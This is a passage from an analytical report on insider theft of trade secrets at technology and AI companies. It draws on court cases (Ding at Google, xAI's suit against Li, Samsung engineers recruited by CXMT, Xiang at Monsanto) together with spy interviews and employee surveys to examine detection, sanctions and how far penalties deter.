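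The argument over loss points to a weakness in punishment as a deterrent. American sentences for this crime depend heavily on how much money the owner lost or the thief meant to take, so a thief who is clumsy or caught early tends to get a short sentence. A thief who makes full use of the secret would deserve a long one, but by then he may be living in a country that won't extradite him. An engineer who expects to succeed therefore has little reason to fear a long sentence.

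Judges have good reasons to punish larger losses more severely, and the sentencing guidelines count intended loss as well as actual loss. But intended loss is hard to prove when the thief has done little with the files.

### Sanctions on Ding's backers

On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with its investor, MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, blocks the property of MiraclePlus's investment funds and prohibits transactions with them, except for the import of goods. It also bars them from foreign exchange and bank transfers under American jurisdiction.

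The government had first used this law only in February, against a Russian businessman and two companies over trade secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected to the October sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures."

For an incubator that invests $300,000 at a time, losing access to the dollar system could cost far more than any one start-up is worth. That gives other Chinese investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. It's less clear whether the penalty would have deterred MiraclePlus, since prosecutors presented it at trial as one of the parties Ding deceived. The threat of sanctions can deter an investor only if it suspects a theft. MiraclePlus had some grounds for suspicion, because Ding's slides advertised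 a copy of Google's platform. The sanctions also came almost three years after the investment, when Ding, Zhisuan's founder, had already been sentenced to prison.

### Would a 60-day review have caught him?

CERT's researchers estimated that about 70% of departing insiders who steal commit their last theft within 60 days of leaving. If Google had reviewed the 60 days before Ding resigned, it would have checked his activity from 27 October 2023 onward.

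| Event | Time before he resigned | Within 60 days? | Likely to appear in Google's records of his work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First uploads of Google documents | 19 months | No | Yes |
| Last uploads of the stolen secrets | About 8 months | No | Yes |
| Video for MiraclePlus sent to his personal account | 129 days | No | Yes |
| Laptop in China while his badge was in use in California | 18 days | Yes | Yes |
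| Download to his own computer | Less than 14 days | Yes | Probably not |

The review would have missed every upload of the stolen secrets. CERT's curve puts fewer than 1% of last thefts more than 240 days before departure, which makes a case like this look very rare. But CERT fitted the curve to only 26 discovered thefts, and Google discovered this one through a tip.

The final download fell within the 60 days, but a review of Ding's work computer would probably not have shown it, because the files went from his private account to his private laptop. Google also ran the cloud service, so its servers may have held a record. However, an employer checking a departing engineer's logs would not normally search its customers' private accounts, and most companies do not own the cloud service their employees use.

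The case could nevertheless count as evidence for the 60-day rule. A researcher who treated the download as Ding's last theft would record a theft less than two weeks before Ding left, which fits the rule. The disagreement between Chhabria and the prosecutors over whether the download was a separate crime is therefore also a problem for anyone who counts such cases. Even when a theft falls inside the review period, the review helps only if the company can see the theft.

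A 60-day review might still have worked indirectly, because an investigator who noticed that Ding's laptop and badge were on different continents would have had good reason to look further back. The most useful rule would have been to search Ding's entire period of employment once Google had found the first 66 files. Fuller had those files on 8 December, so such a search would have found the rest almost three weeks before the tip.

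### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Li in August 2025. Its complaint contains allegations that no court had ruled on when it filed them. They appear in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

Li finished a doctorate in computer science in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok. According to the complaint, xAI let him sell about $7 million of his shares, and he received the last of the money on 25 July 2025. xAI says he copied trade secrets to his own devices the same day. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was to start on 19 August. The complaint does not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege that Li ever worked there.

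xAI says that it found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of its security logs. It also says that Li admitted the theft in meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten note, with a criminal lawyer present, and that he admitted trying to cover his tracks. A written confession would be strong evidence, but the public account of it comes from the company that is suing him.

If xAI's dates are right, this is the sort of theft a departure review is designed to find. The copying happened three days before Li resigned, and the company noticed it 17 days after it happened, before he was due to start his new job. Google took 19 months to discover the extent of Ding's thefts.

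xAI detected the copying quickly but did not get everything back. Li handed over devices on 18 August and gave xAI permission to search them. But the complaint alleges that on 11 August, the day xAI found the copying, he had changed the password to an important account that held downloaded secrets. xAI says it also found accounts that he had not disclosed. A company in this position depends on the suspect to name every copy. An automatic block on 25 July would have avoided this problem.

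The share sale may also have weakened a deterrent. An employer can threaten to withhold shares it has not yet paid out, and a well-paid engineer may find that a more immediate worry than prison. xAI could no longer make that threat over the $7 million Li had already received. The company could have checked his logs when he asked to cash out, since a large share sale is one sign that an employee may be about to leave.

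### Chips, conversations and model weights

In 2026, US prosecutors charged Samaneh Ghandali and two other people over Google chip secrets that they allegedly sent to Iran. If the charges are true, Google lost chip secrets again, either after Ding's prosecution had made the danger obvious to the industry or before Google had fully fixed the weaknesses that his case exposed.

In October 2026, prosecutors accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and a court ordered him to remain in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Prosecutors had argued that he had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia. Limits on copying files don't stop a hidden microphone from picking up business plans and algorithmic insights that people discuss aloud, though it can't capture model weights.

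None of these cases is known to have involved model weights. The jury convicted Ding over secrets about chips, networks and the software that runs them. The Ghandali charges concern chip secrets, and Bloomberg Government's report on the xAI suit describes the material only as trade secrets about Grok.

Ding's failure offers less reassurance to a company worried about theft of its model weights. His documents described how to build a supercomputer. To profit from them, he needed chips, money and a capable team, and Chhabria doubted he could even get his company started. A thief with a model's weights would need only the chips to run it, or a buyer who had them.

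## Whether insiders expected to be prosecuted

A prison sentence can deter an engineer only if the engineer thinks of it before the theft. Most of the engineers in the court cases hid what they were doing, so they were worried about something, but it may have been a lawsuit or the loss of a job offer rather than prison.

### Four beliefs about the risk

An insider who is about to copy a file may or may not believe that:

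- the company's rules or the law forbid it;
- the employer may notice;
- a court may punish it;
- the punishment would reach someone who has gone abroad.

People can hold some of these beliefs without the others. An engineer may know that company policy forbids copying code but assume that nobody checks. Another, who is already leaving, may expect the company to find out but think it can do nothing worse than fire them.

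In the economic model, the first belief affects M, the moral cost of stealing. The other three are multiplied to give p, the perceived certainty of punishment. Suppose an engineer sees a 50% chance that the employer will notice a theft, a 20% chance that a court would then convict anyone within its reach, and a 50% chance of still being within reach. Then p is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. If the engineer came to believe that the employer notices every theft, p would rise only to 10%. If the engineer instead came to believe that courts convict everyone within reach whose theft is noticed, p would rise to 25%. If the engineer thinks any of the three chances is zero, p is zero, and a longer sentence does not change that.

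Nobody can observe these beliefs directly, and most of the conduct that hints at them has other explanations.

| Belief | Conduct that bears on it | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The rules forbid it | Signing a confidentiality agreement | People sign papers without reading them |
| The employer may notice | Deleting files or lying in an exit interview | The employee wants to hide a job with a competitor |
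| A court may punish it | Agreeing on a signal in case of arrest | Few, but such evidence is rare |
| Punishment would reach them abroad | Leaving on a one-way ticket suggests they think it would not | A new job or family abroad |

### What hiding a theft shows

In CERT's study of thefts for foreign organisations, Collins and colleagues found that 27 of the 29 insiders tried to conceal their actions. Some lied in exit interviews, logged in with other people's credentials or deleted files. One had a foreign company send its payments to his relatives.

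In CERT's earlier study of 48 thefts, Moore and colleagues recorded explicit deception in only 31% of cases: 22% of those involving entitled independents, who mostly steal alone for a new job, and 43% of those involving ambitious leaders, who steal for a larger purpose. About two-thirds of the 29 foreign cases involved ambitious leaders, but that explains little of the gap, because at the earlier study's rates such a mixture would produce explicit deception in about 36% of cases, far below 93%. The researchers probably counted different things, since a thief can delete a file without lying to anyone.

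Hiding a theft shows that the insider expected trouble if somebody found out, but not what kind of trouble. An engineer who has accepted a job with a competitor has good reason to hide the copying even if theft carries no criminal penalty, because the current employer could cut off access before the copying is finished, sue, or warn the new employer, which might withdraw its offer. One thief in the earlier study told his manager that he had no job lined up, although he had told a co-worker about his new position at a competitor. That lie doesn't show that he expected to be prosecuted, because many honest employees also hide their job plans.

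Many of the entitled independents hid very little. Moore and colleagues write that they "did not exhibit great concern with being caught". One insider who had been refused a raise stole the client database and, as he left, threatened to put the company out of business. In another case, a thief demonstrated a slightly altered version of his former employer's software at a trade show, where his old colleagues saw it and alerted the authorities.

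In 11 of the 27 entitled-independent cases (41%), the insider had signed an intellectual property agreement. Only six of the 27 insiders explicitly deceived their employer, so at least five of those who signed broke their agreement without any recorded deception. They had been told that the company owned the material, and apparently did not expect serious consequences for taking it.

The researchers suggest that insiders who have signed an agreement are more likely to deceive. If so, the agreements may make some thieves more careful without making them honest. A simpler explanation is that companies that use such agreements are also more likely to ask departing employees whether they have kept anything, and employees who aren't asked have no occasion to lie. One ambitious leader lied when his employer asked whether he had returned everything, as his agreement required. Low rates of deception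 may therefore partly reflect employers not asking departing employees what they kept.

In their model of the crime, Moore and colleagues hypothesize that worry about getting caught holds a thief back, but that a successful lie reduces this worry and so leads to more theft.

### Haitao Xiang's searches

Haitao Xiang worked on farming software at a subsidiary of the agricultural company Monsanto. His case is unusual because his web searches mentioned accusation and evidence. They included "as evidence to accuse me" and "company information to the third party", according to the appeals court's opinion, *United States of America v. Haitao Xiang* (Loken, 2023).

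St. Louis Magazine's *Haitao Xiang was a quiet scientist at Monsanto* infers that Xiang made the searches to find the right English words for an email, although they look like an attempt to check whether he could go to prison. In 2015, he had applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits scientists from overseas, sending his CV from his work email account. Before he met the recruiters in April 2016, he emailed a scientist at the US Department of Agriculture to ask for a letter of recommendation. He wanted the letter to leave out the details of his work so that it could not be used as evidence "against me by Monsanto".

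Xiang therefore believed that his employer might find out about the application and use it against him. He may have been thinking of dismissal or a lawsuit. The email does not mention prosecutors, and the evidence that worried him was a letter, not a stolen file. But he had downloaded the secret at the centre of the case to his work laptop that February. It was an 86-page description of software that advises farmers how much nitrogen to apply.

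Xiang resigned in May 2017. At his exit interview on 9 June, he denied keeping or sharing any of Monsanto's confidential material, and the company's staff confronted him with the searches. He signed an agreement not to keep anything belonging to Monsanto, then rented a car and left for Chicago's O'Hare airport. Between 1:18 and 1:40 the next morning, before his 7:50 flight, somebody saved Monsanto's confidential documents onto a memory card he was carrying.

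If Xiang made those copies, as the timing suggests, learning that the company suspected him did not stop him. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, also downloaded stolen files after an interview with his employer's investigator. Both men had reason to think their employers were watching them, and both were about to be out of reach.

Customs officers took Xiang's phone, laptop and memory card as he was on his way to the plane, but let him board. Loken notes that neither he nor anyone acting for him asked for the devices back. His behaviour over the next two years is better evidence of what he expected than the searches. He knew the US government had the card, but he returned to Missouri several times to see his wife and daughter. FBI agents arrested him there in November 2019, the day before he was due to fly back to China. "He just never thought it was going to end with his arrest," the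 supervisor of the FBI's counterintelligence squad in St. Louis told the magazine.

She was giving her impression of another person's thoughts, and Xiang may have decided that seeing his family was worth the risk. But he had some reason to think he was safe. Officials had let him leave, and nobody charged him any of the times he came back. Jiunn-ren Chen, a colleague at the same subsidiary, had allegedly downloaded 63 files of trade secrets a year before Xiang left. Chen flew to China with his family on one-way tickets, and prosecutors never charged him. Xiang knew Chen, but it is unclear whether he knew about the files.

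Xiang pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage. In April 2022, the judge sentenced him to 29 months in prison, three years of supervised release and a $150,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage Conspiracy*. The advisory range was 10 to 16 months, so even an insider who had studied the sentencing guidelines would have expected a shorter sentence. When he was sentenced, Xiang had served nearly all of the 29 months, but immigration authorities were still holding him seven months later.

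At his sentencing hearing, Xiang apologised to Monsanto, the government and his family, and said he had "truly learned" his lesson. Defendants have a strong reason to express regret before they are sentenced, and Xiang said nothing about what he had thought of the risk in 2017. Statements on appeal have the same weakness. *100% 삼성 것* ("100% Samsung's"), a Korean news article (Chae, 2026), describes a former Samsung manager who received a heavy sentence for giving memory-chip secrets to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT and first admitted wrongdoing at his appeal. By then an admission could help reduce his sentence, so it is poor evidence of what he believed when he joined the scheme.

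### Insiders who had courts in mind

Korean prosecutors have described much clearer signs that other former Samsung employees accused of helping CXMT foresaw legal trouble. Financial News' *'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future* (2025) reports that members of the group told one another to act as if South Korea's intelligence service were always watching and to send four heart symbols if arrested. A researcher copied a 600-step manufacturing process into a notebook by hand because he feared that security systems would detect a phone or computer. SamMobile reports that the group also had a code for travel bans, so its members had considered that they might be barred from leaving the country.

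If the prosecutors are right, these people held all four beliefs and still went ahead. CXMT offered them two to four times their previous pay, sometimes with a full year's salary in advance. Korean law allowed up to 15 years in prison for such leaks, but suspended sentences and prison terms under five years were not uncommon. A recruit who knew this could have taken the threat of arrest seriously and still thought the job was worth the risk.

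U.S. prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali and her husband, Mohammad Khosravi, began thinking about courts only after Google had caught her. Google cut off Ghandali's access in August 2023, and she signed an affidavit saying she had not shared its confidential information with outsiders. The couple then looked up how long a phone company kept "messages to print out for court", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. They could have had a civil suit in mind rather than a prosecution.

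Prosecutors say the couple went on to photograph hundreds of computer screens over several months. On the night before they flew to Iran that December, Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of her husband's work screen. If these allegations are true, fear of prosecution did not stop the couple from copying but changed how they did it, since photographs leave fewer traces than file transfers. Hiding evidence also exposed them to up to 20 years in prison for obstruction, compared with 10 for each count of theft. Like Xiang, they were in the United States when agents arrested them.

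Chenguang Gong, the engineer who stole missile-detection technology, wrote in a 2019 email that he "took a risk" by travelling to China to seek funding, because he worked for an American military company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He knew the trips could get him into trouble, but he didn't say whether he meant trouble with his employer or with the law.

One-way tickets are similarly ambiguous evidence. Xiang's new job in Nanjing began on 12 June 2017, two days after his flight, so he would have needed a one-way ticket even if he had stolen nothing. Weibao Wang of Apple bought his within hours of an FBI search of his home, which suggests that he feared prosecution and thought China would protect him. But prosecutors date his thefts to the months and years before the search, so his flight is weak evidence of what he believed when he copied the files.

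### What imprisoned spies said about risk

Researchers can ask offenders what they were thinking instead of guessing from their behaviour. American intelligence agencies did this in Project Slammer, which began in 1983. Its researchers interviewed and psychologically assessed more than 40 imprisoned spies, according to Wilder (2017) in *The Psychology of Espionage*.

The CIA's research proposal *Understanding Espionage* included questions about what spies had assumed about detection and how they reacted to the possible consequences. It limited the study to convicted spies who had exhausted their appeals and called for immunity from further prosecution for the same offence, which removed some of their reasons to lie. It still warned that prisoners might mislead the interviewers, so it also called for interviews with spouses, friends and co-workers.

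The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes the spies as feeling special and deserving when they started. They thought they were only doing what others often did, saw spying as a victimless crime, and felt isolated from the consequences. They also found security measures easy to get around, and concluded that the information would have been better protected if it were very important. In the economic model, weak controls therefore raised the chance of success, made spying seem less wrong, and perhaps made it seem less risky.

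Most spies felt remorse only after their arrest, and mainly over their own stress and the pain they had caused their families. Some had considered confessing earlier, but they did not know how to do it without "a deep plunge into punishment", and even asking seemed dangerous enough that it could deter them. So they did think about prison, but often too late for the threat to prevent the crime, and by then it gave them a reason to keep quiet.

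Wilder reports that many insiders who were caught told investigators they had been certain they could avoid detection. The CIA officer Harold Nicholson began spying after his colleague Aldrich Ames was arrested, because he thought he could evade it better than Ames had. Ames was sentenced to life without parole, but his case does not seem to have deterred Nicholson.

Ames told the *New York Times* that he was shocked and scared when the Soviet authorities arrested the agents he had betrayed. The arrests set off a hunt for the source. He said that if he had known the Soviets would do that, he would have either kept the names to himself or passed them on one at a time. The second option is another example of how fear of detection can change the way a crime is committed without preventing it.

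These accounts have serious limits as evidence about engineers. The interim report covered only men, most of whom had volunteered to spy, and described itself as work in progress. It does not say how many spies held each belief. Many of the spies had sold government secrets to a hostile power, which few people could confuse with taking their own work to a new job. Prisoners explaining their choices years later may also prefer to say that they saw no other way out, rather than that they weighed the risk and took it. Wilder adds that researchers can find warning signs after an arrest that were far from obvious at the time.

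Hindsight also makes offenders look more foolish than they were. Suppose 100 insiders each correctly estimate that they have a 10% chance of going to prison, and ten of them do. An interviewer who meets only those ten may conclude that they misjudged the odds, because they all expected to get away with it. Spies who were certain of escaping were overconfident, but an insider who thought it likely may have judged the odds correctly.

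### Why they went ahead and what heavier penalties would change

Heavier penalties do little to deter overconfident insiders, who think they are very unlikely to be punished. If an engineer thinks the chance of punishment is 1%, doubling a $3 million penalty adds only $30,000 to the expected cost of stealing. Catching people early might correct their overconfidence, but Xiang and Ding apparently carried on after their employers had questioned them. A company that confronts an employee therefore needs to secure the files at the same time.

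Many of the entitled independents seem to have believed they owned what they took. They hid little and often had no plan for using it. People who don't think they are doing anything punishable won't be deterred more by a maximum sentence of 20 years than by one of ten. Engineers could learn from a widely reported prosecution that copying code they wrote can be a crime, but they would learn this nearly as well from a short sentence as from a long one.

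**Plans to leave the country** can make any prison sentence irrelevant, provided the insider stays away. Xiang came back because his family was in Missouri. If he had expected a long sentence, he might have left the files alone, or he might have taken them and stayed abroad. Heavier penalties could therefore deter some thefts but make other thieves harder to arrest.

**Some insiders may have correctly estimated that the risk of punishment was low.** Penalties have the best chance of deterring these insiders, because they weigh costs against gains. The Samsung group is the most likely example. Even so, a recruit who is sure of gaining $2 million and sees a 20% chance of punishment will be deterred only if the punishment seems worse than losing $10 million. If the chance rose to 40%, that threshold would fall to $5 million.

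The evidence does not show how often each explanation applies. A sense of ownership fits the entitled independents better than calculation does, while the organised thefts for foreign companies look more calculated. Overconfidence has the most direct support from offenders' own accounts, but those offenders were spies.

Some of the Slammer spies wanted to stop, and heavier penalties could also make insiders like them less willing to come forward. The interim report suggested giving spies a safer way to approach the authorities. A company could similarly promise not to sue or report employees who return files before anyone has used them. That might recover some chip designs, but it would be less reassuring with model weights, since the company would have to take the employee's word that no other copy existed.

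## Surveys and scenario experiments with employees

Surveys are the main way to reach employees who thought about taking a file and decided against it, because offenders' accounts come only from people who went ahead with a theft. Researchers have asked engineers and office workers what they would do with a former employer's secrets, what they think of their company's security rules, and what they think would happen if they broke them.

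### How a scenario experiment works

In a scenario experiment, employees read a short story about someone in a position like their own. For example, an engineer joins a competitor, and the new team could use something confidential from the old job. Some employees, chosen at random, read that the engineer copied a file, while the rest read that the engineer only remembers what was in it. Everyone then answers the same questions about whether it is right to share the information, whether other people do it, how the new boss would react, and whether they would do it themselves. Because the versions are assigned at random, any difference between the two groups' answers must come from the changed detail or from chance.

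People may find it easier to be honest about a fictional character than about their own record. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance asked employees how likely they would be to do what the character in a story had done.

The answers are still only intentions, and research on security training gives some idea of how far behaviour can lag behind them. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies of such training. Attitudes, knowledge and other predictors of behaviour improved by 1.02 standard deviations, enough to lift an average employee above about 85% of untrained colleagues. Behaviour improved by only 0.36 standard deviations, enough to lift that employee above about 64% of them, and the margin of error included no improvement.

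Rare behaviour is also hard to study with surveys. If one engineer in 1,000 would ever steal a trade secret, a sample of 260 engineers has a 77% chance of including none who would, in which case the average answer describes only people who would never steal.

### Copying a secret and remembering it

In *Experimental Approach to the Study of Normative Failures* (2003), legal scholar Yuval Feldman used data from 173 high-tech employees to examine why neither the law nor social pressure reliably stops engineers in Silicon Valley from taking secrets to a new job. The law can fail because employees don't expect punishment, don't accept the rules as legitimate or don't know what the rules are.

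Social pressure has a different weakness. Littering annoys everyone nearby, but an engineer who shares a secret harms the old employer and helps the new colleagues they will work with for the next few years. Employees may also misjudge how many of their peers share secrets. If one engineer in ten does so but most engineers think half do, an honest newcomer may feel naive for keeping quiet.

A later experiment, reported in *Psychological Aspects of Trade Secrets* (Feldman, 2005), separately varied whether the employee had copied the information and whether the employee had created it. In the control version, the employee had learned the secret from the employer and had it only in memory. In the second version, the employee had developed the secret, and in the third, the employee had downloaded it to a personal computer.

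*The Behavioral Foundations of Trade Secrets* (Feldman, 2006) reports results from 260 Silicon Valley employees. Whether employees had downloaded a secret or remembered it affected almost everything Feldman measured, including how common they thought sharing was and whether they would do it. They were more reluctant to share a secret they had downloaded. Whether they had created the secret affected only their moral judgement.

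This partly supports CERT's account of the entitled independent, who takes work he feels is his own. Authorship changed how wrong the act seemed, but had no detectable effect on whether people intended to share the information. The experiment may have missed a small effect. If Feldman divided the 260 people evenly among three versions, each group had about 87 members, and groups of that size would often fail to reveal a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations. The sample was also not random, and engineers willing to answer questions about trade secrets may be more scrupulous than those who decline.

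The Justice Department treats taking a memorised secret as theft, but these employees saw it differently. Such attitudes make conscience a weaker safeguard for an AI company's algorithmic insights than for its model weights. An engineer who would never copy a model's weights might still feel free to tell a new employer how the old one trained it.

### What the new employer would think

Feldman also examined why downloading made people less willing to share. The most important *mediator*, an intermediate step between a cause and its effect, was the approval they expected from the new employer. Employees apparently thought a new boss would welcome what they knew but be less happy about files copied from a competitor.

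To illustrate such an analysis with invented numbers, suppose that downloading lowers the new employer's expected approval by two points on a seven-point scale, and that each point of expected approval goes with a 0.3-point rise in willingness to share. If downloading lowers willingness by one point in total, expected approval accounts for 0.6 points, or 60%, of that fall.

The analysis is less reliable than the experiment itself because Feldman randomly assigned who read about a download, but not who expected approval. Participants who already wanted to share the information might have persuaded themselves that the new boss would approve.

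If the result is right, a company that hires from its rivals can prevent some thefts by telling recruits before they resign that it doesn't want their old employer's files. This takes little effort and reaches people at the stage when many of the thieves in CERT's cases did their copying. Penalties for companies that accept stolen secrets, such as the fine on Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, give companies a reason to be sincere about this. But a recruiter who wants the files will give the opposite message. The staff whom the Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly hired for Samsung's secrets had little reason to expect it to disapprove.

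### The law as a moral message

A law can change behaviour by attaching bad consequences to an act, but it can also do so by leading people to believe that the act is wrong or that most others avoid it. In *The Expressive Function of Trade Secret Law*, Feldman (2009) tried to separate these effects by reminding employees of trade-secret law before they answered, a technique called *priming*. He then used path analysis, a set of linked equations, to estimate how much of the law's effect came through each. The law influenced employees mainly through their moral views, and less through the social and career consequences they expected.

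In the decision inequality, the reminder raised M, the employee's moral reluctance to steal, more than it raised p × C, the expected penalty. A company could therefore benefit from telling employees at exit interviews that taking files is a crime and explaining whom it hurts, even if they think prosecution is unlikely.

This result is in some tension with the one about authorship. If moral judgement strongly affects what people intend to do, then creating the secret, which changed their moral judgement, should also have changed their intentions. Perhaps the change in judgement was too small for its effect on intentions to be detectable in a sample of this size. Both articles rest on 260 high-tech employees in Silicon Valley, probably the same ones, so they confirm each other less than they seem to. The effect of a reminder read minutes before a questionnaire may also have worn off by the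 time an engineer resigns a year later.

### Protection procedures that lower loyalty

Companies also try to influence their employees, and some of their methods may backfire. For *Should I Keep a Secret?*, David Hannah interviewed 111 employees of two high-tech organisations about their obligation to protect trade secrets. He distinguished access restrictions from handling procedures. Access restrictions, such as a locked laboratory, keep employees away from secrets. Handling procedures, such as a rule about marking documents "confidential", tell employees what to do with the secrets they have.

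Employees who were more familiar with the handling procedures felt a stronger obligation to protect secrets, while those more familiar with the access restrictions felt a weaker one. Both relationships depended on how far employees believed the company enforced the procedures. One explanation is that employees see access restrictions as a sign of distrust and handling procedures as a sign that the company trusts them with its secrets.

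Hannah did not assign restrictions at random, so other explanations are possible. The employees who know most about access restrictions may be those who encounter them most often, perhaps because they have junior jobs and little attachment to the company. A weaker sense of obligation also does not mean that an employee will steal.

Restrictions can be worth having even if they cause resentment. In the earlier illustration, cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 lowered the yearly chance of a theft from 63% to 5%. If the new restrictions made each of the 50 twice as likely to steal, the chance would still be about 10%. The resentment of the other 950 matters less for this file, which they can no longer open, but it could put other secrets at risk. A company can reduce the harm by explaining the restriction and giving clear handling rules to the people who keep their access.

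### Fear of punishment at work

Much more research concerns employees who break computer-security rules. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users in eight companies. They tested whether knowing about a company's security measures makes punishment seem more certain and severe, and whether this makes people less inclined to misuse the company's systems. Awareness of security policies, training and computer monitoring all appeared to deter misuse. The perceived severity of punishment had more effect than its perceived certainty, and both effects varied with people's moral standards.

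The result on severity reverses the usual finding in criminology, and most later work on employees doesn't support it either. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications from 2000 to 2022. In at least nine of them, certainty mattered more than severity, while only D'Arcy's study and one other clearly found the opposite. In two studies by Herath and Rao, employees who expected harsher punishment were less willing to comply. Li and colleagues found in 2010 that severe sanctions helped only with employees who had very few scruples about misusing the internet at work. Among the rest, harsh sanctions reduced the intention to comply, which is consistent with threats crowding out conscience.

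Monitoring can also have side effects. In a 2018 experiment by Khansa and colleagues, monitoring reduced personal internet use at work but also loyalty. A 2011 survey by Posey and colleagues linked monitoring to more computer abuse, although companies with more abuse may simply monitor more.

Of the 53 publications, 49 relied only on what employees reported about themselves. Employees who want to look respectable may say both that punishment is likely and that they would never break the rules. These two answers will then be correlated even if punishment deters nobody.

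Two of the exceptions used company records. Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) studied what happened when a company punished employees for breaking its rules on internet use. Colleagues who had not been punished also changed their behaviour, an effect known as general deterrence, and the change lasted until the data ended three months later. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. Glassman and colleagues (2015) compared three parts of an internet filter, which blocked sites, limited their use or asked the employee for confirmation. The request for confirmation reduced personal browsing most. A similar prompt might stop an engineer from absent-mindedly uploading a design document to a personal account, but someone who has planned the upload will click through it.

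### Excuses, grievances and money

Criminologists use the term *neutralization* for the excuses that let people break a rule without thinking of themselves as rule-breakers. An engineer might say that everyone keeps copies, that nobody will be hurt, or that the company owes them something. When Siponen and Vance included such excuses in their statistical model in 2010, neither formal punishment nor the disapproval of others had a significant effect on employees' intention to break security rules.

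This result doesn't prove sanctions are useless. The model tests whether, among employees who accept the same excuses, those who fear punishment more are more obedient. If a credible threat works partly by making excuses harder to believe, this comparison leaves out that part of its effect.

More recent work gives punishment a larger role. *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025) reports a survey of 246 British employees about plugging in removable devices and opening unsafe links. Excuses weakened the effect of sanctions, but strict sanctions could offset the excuses. Both acts are usually careless rather than malicious, and an employee has much less invested in using a convenient USB drive than in a program they spent three years writing.

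*Going beyond deterrence* (2022) is closer to insider theft because it surveyed employees about deliberate abuse of their employer's information systems. Employees who wanted money, or who felt their employer had broken its promises to them, reported more abuse. The threat of punishment by the employer had no direct effect on abuse. It changed the influence of financial motives but not of grievances.

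The full model explained 46% of the variation in abuse. The researchers measured the importance of each part with f², the drop in explained variation when that part is removed, divided by the variation the full model leaves unexplained. It was 0.195 for self-control and 0.048 for deterrence. Removing self-control would therefore reduce the explained variation to about 36%, compared with about 44% if deterrence were removed.

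If this pattern holds for trade secrets, penalties should deter an engineer who is weighing a job offer more than one who is angry about a refused promotion. Companies can address broken promises more easily than they can change the self-control of current employees.

### Pooled results

Trang and Brendel (2019) pooled 35 studies with 10,547 observations in total. They converted each result into a correlation between beliefs about punishment and compliance with security rules, then corrected for small samples and unreliable questionnaires. Some studies had correlations near or below zero, but after the corrections the average correlation was positive for the certainty and severity of punishment, whether it came from the company or from other people, and for the speed of punishment.

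The average effects were small to medium, and weakest for the speed of punishment. A medium correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which means that beliefs about punishment account for 9% of the variation in compliance. A 2019 meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues found somewhat larger effects for certainty and severity, between 0.3 and 0.5, or 9% to 25% of the variation, which still leaves most of it to other factors.

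Trang and Brendel also found that sanctions had a larger effect in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. That would suggest a larger effect in South Korea than in the United States, but Hovav and D'Arcy compared the two countries directly in 2012 and found that sanctions generally had more influence on Americans than on Koreans. The pooled result is therefore a weak basis for predicting how Samsung's engineers would respond to longer prison sentences.

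The newest and largest analysis, *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls on Employee Information Security* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, combined 183 studies to compare punishment with other influences. Formal controls are official rules and the measures that enforce them. Informal controls are a group's shared values and people's own standards. Informal controls were generally more effective, and their effect was similar across settings. The effect of formal controls depended on national culture, how specific the policy was and how researchers measured behaviour.

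Liu and colleagues also found that formal controls work partly by shaping informal ones. Employees learn what their colleagues expect by seeing which rules the company enforces, and may eventually come to hold the same standards. This agrees with Feldman's finding that trade-secret law works mainly through morality, and is a reason to keep formal rules even if few employees fear the penalty.

### Support instead of threats

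*Perceived organisational support* is an employee's belief that the employer values their work and cares about their well-being. Osterritter (2022), in *Understanding Insider Risk*, a presentation from the CERT programme, recommends building this support alongside monitoring and punishment. The methods include fair procedures, recognition for good work, respectful communication and helpful supervisors. CERT calls this "positive deterrence", although it works by giving employees a reason to be loyal rather than by frightening them. Osterritter warns that relying only on constraints, monitoring and punishment can make the insider threat worse.

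The argument is plausible, and research on fairness is consistent with it. Willison, Warkentin and Johnston (2016) argue that people who feel unfairly treated are more likely to abuse their employer's computers, and that sanctions help restrain them. But Osterritter does not estimate how many trade secret thefts better treatment would prevent. Most of the thieves in CERT's 48 cases had shown no recorded dissatisfaction, so many may have had no complaint that a better manager could have fixed.

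Companies can also reward employees for following the rules. *Organizations' Information Security Policy Compliance* (Chen, Ramamurthy and Wen, 2012) tested punishments and rewards in an online experiment with working employees. Higher levels of either increased the intention to comply. Rewards suit visible acts, such as reporting a suspicious email, but an employer can't see an engineer decide not to copy a file. The nearest equivalent to rewarding that decision is deferred pay, such as shares that an employee forfeits for misconduct.

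### From broken rules to planned theft

Most of the security surveys concern acts such as browsing the web at work or ignoring a password policy. Planned theft for a foreign employer differs from these acts in several ways, some of which tend to make it easier to deter and others harder.

Punishment may matter more for serious acts. Trang and Brendel found that the effect of punishment severity rose from small to medium when the behaviour was malicious or partly so. This may be because people weigh costs and benefits before an act like selling a chip design, but probably not before a minor violation. However, the researchers classed only one of their studies, on software piracy, as fully malicious, and had to group it with milder offences such as unauthorised access. The finding is therefore weak evidence about espionage.

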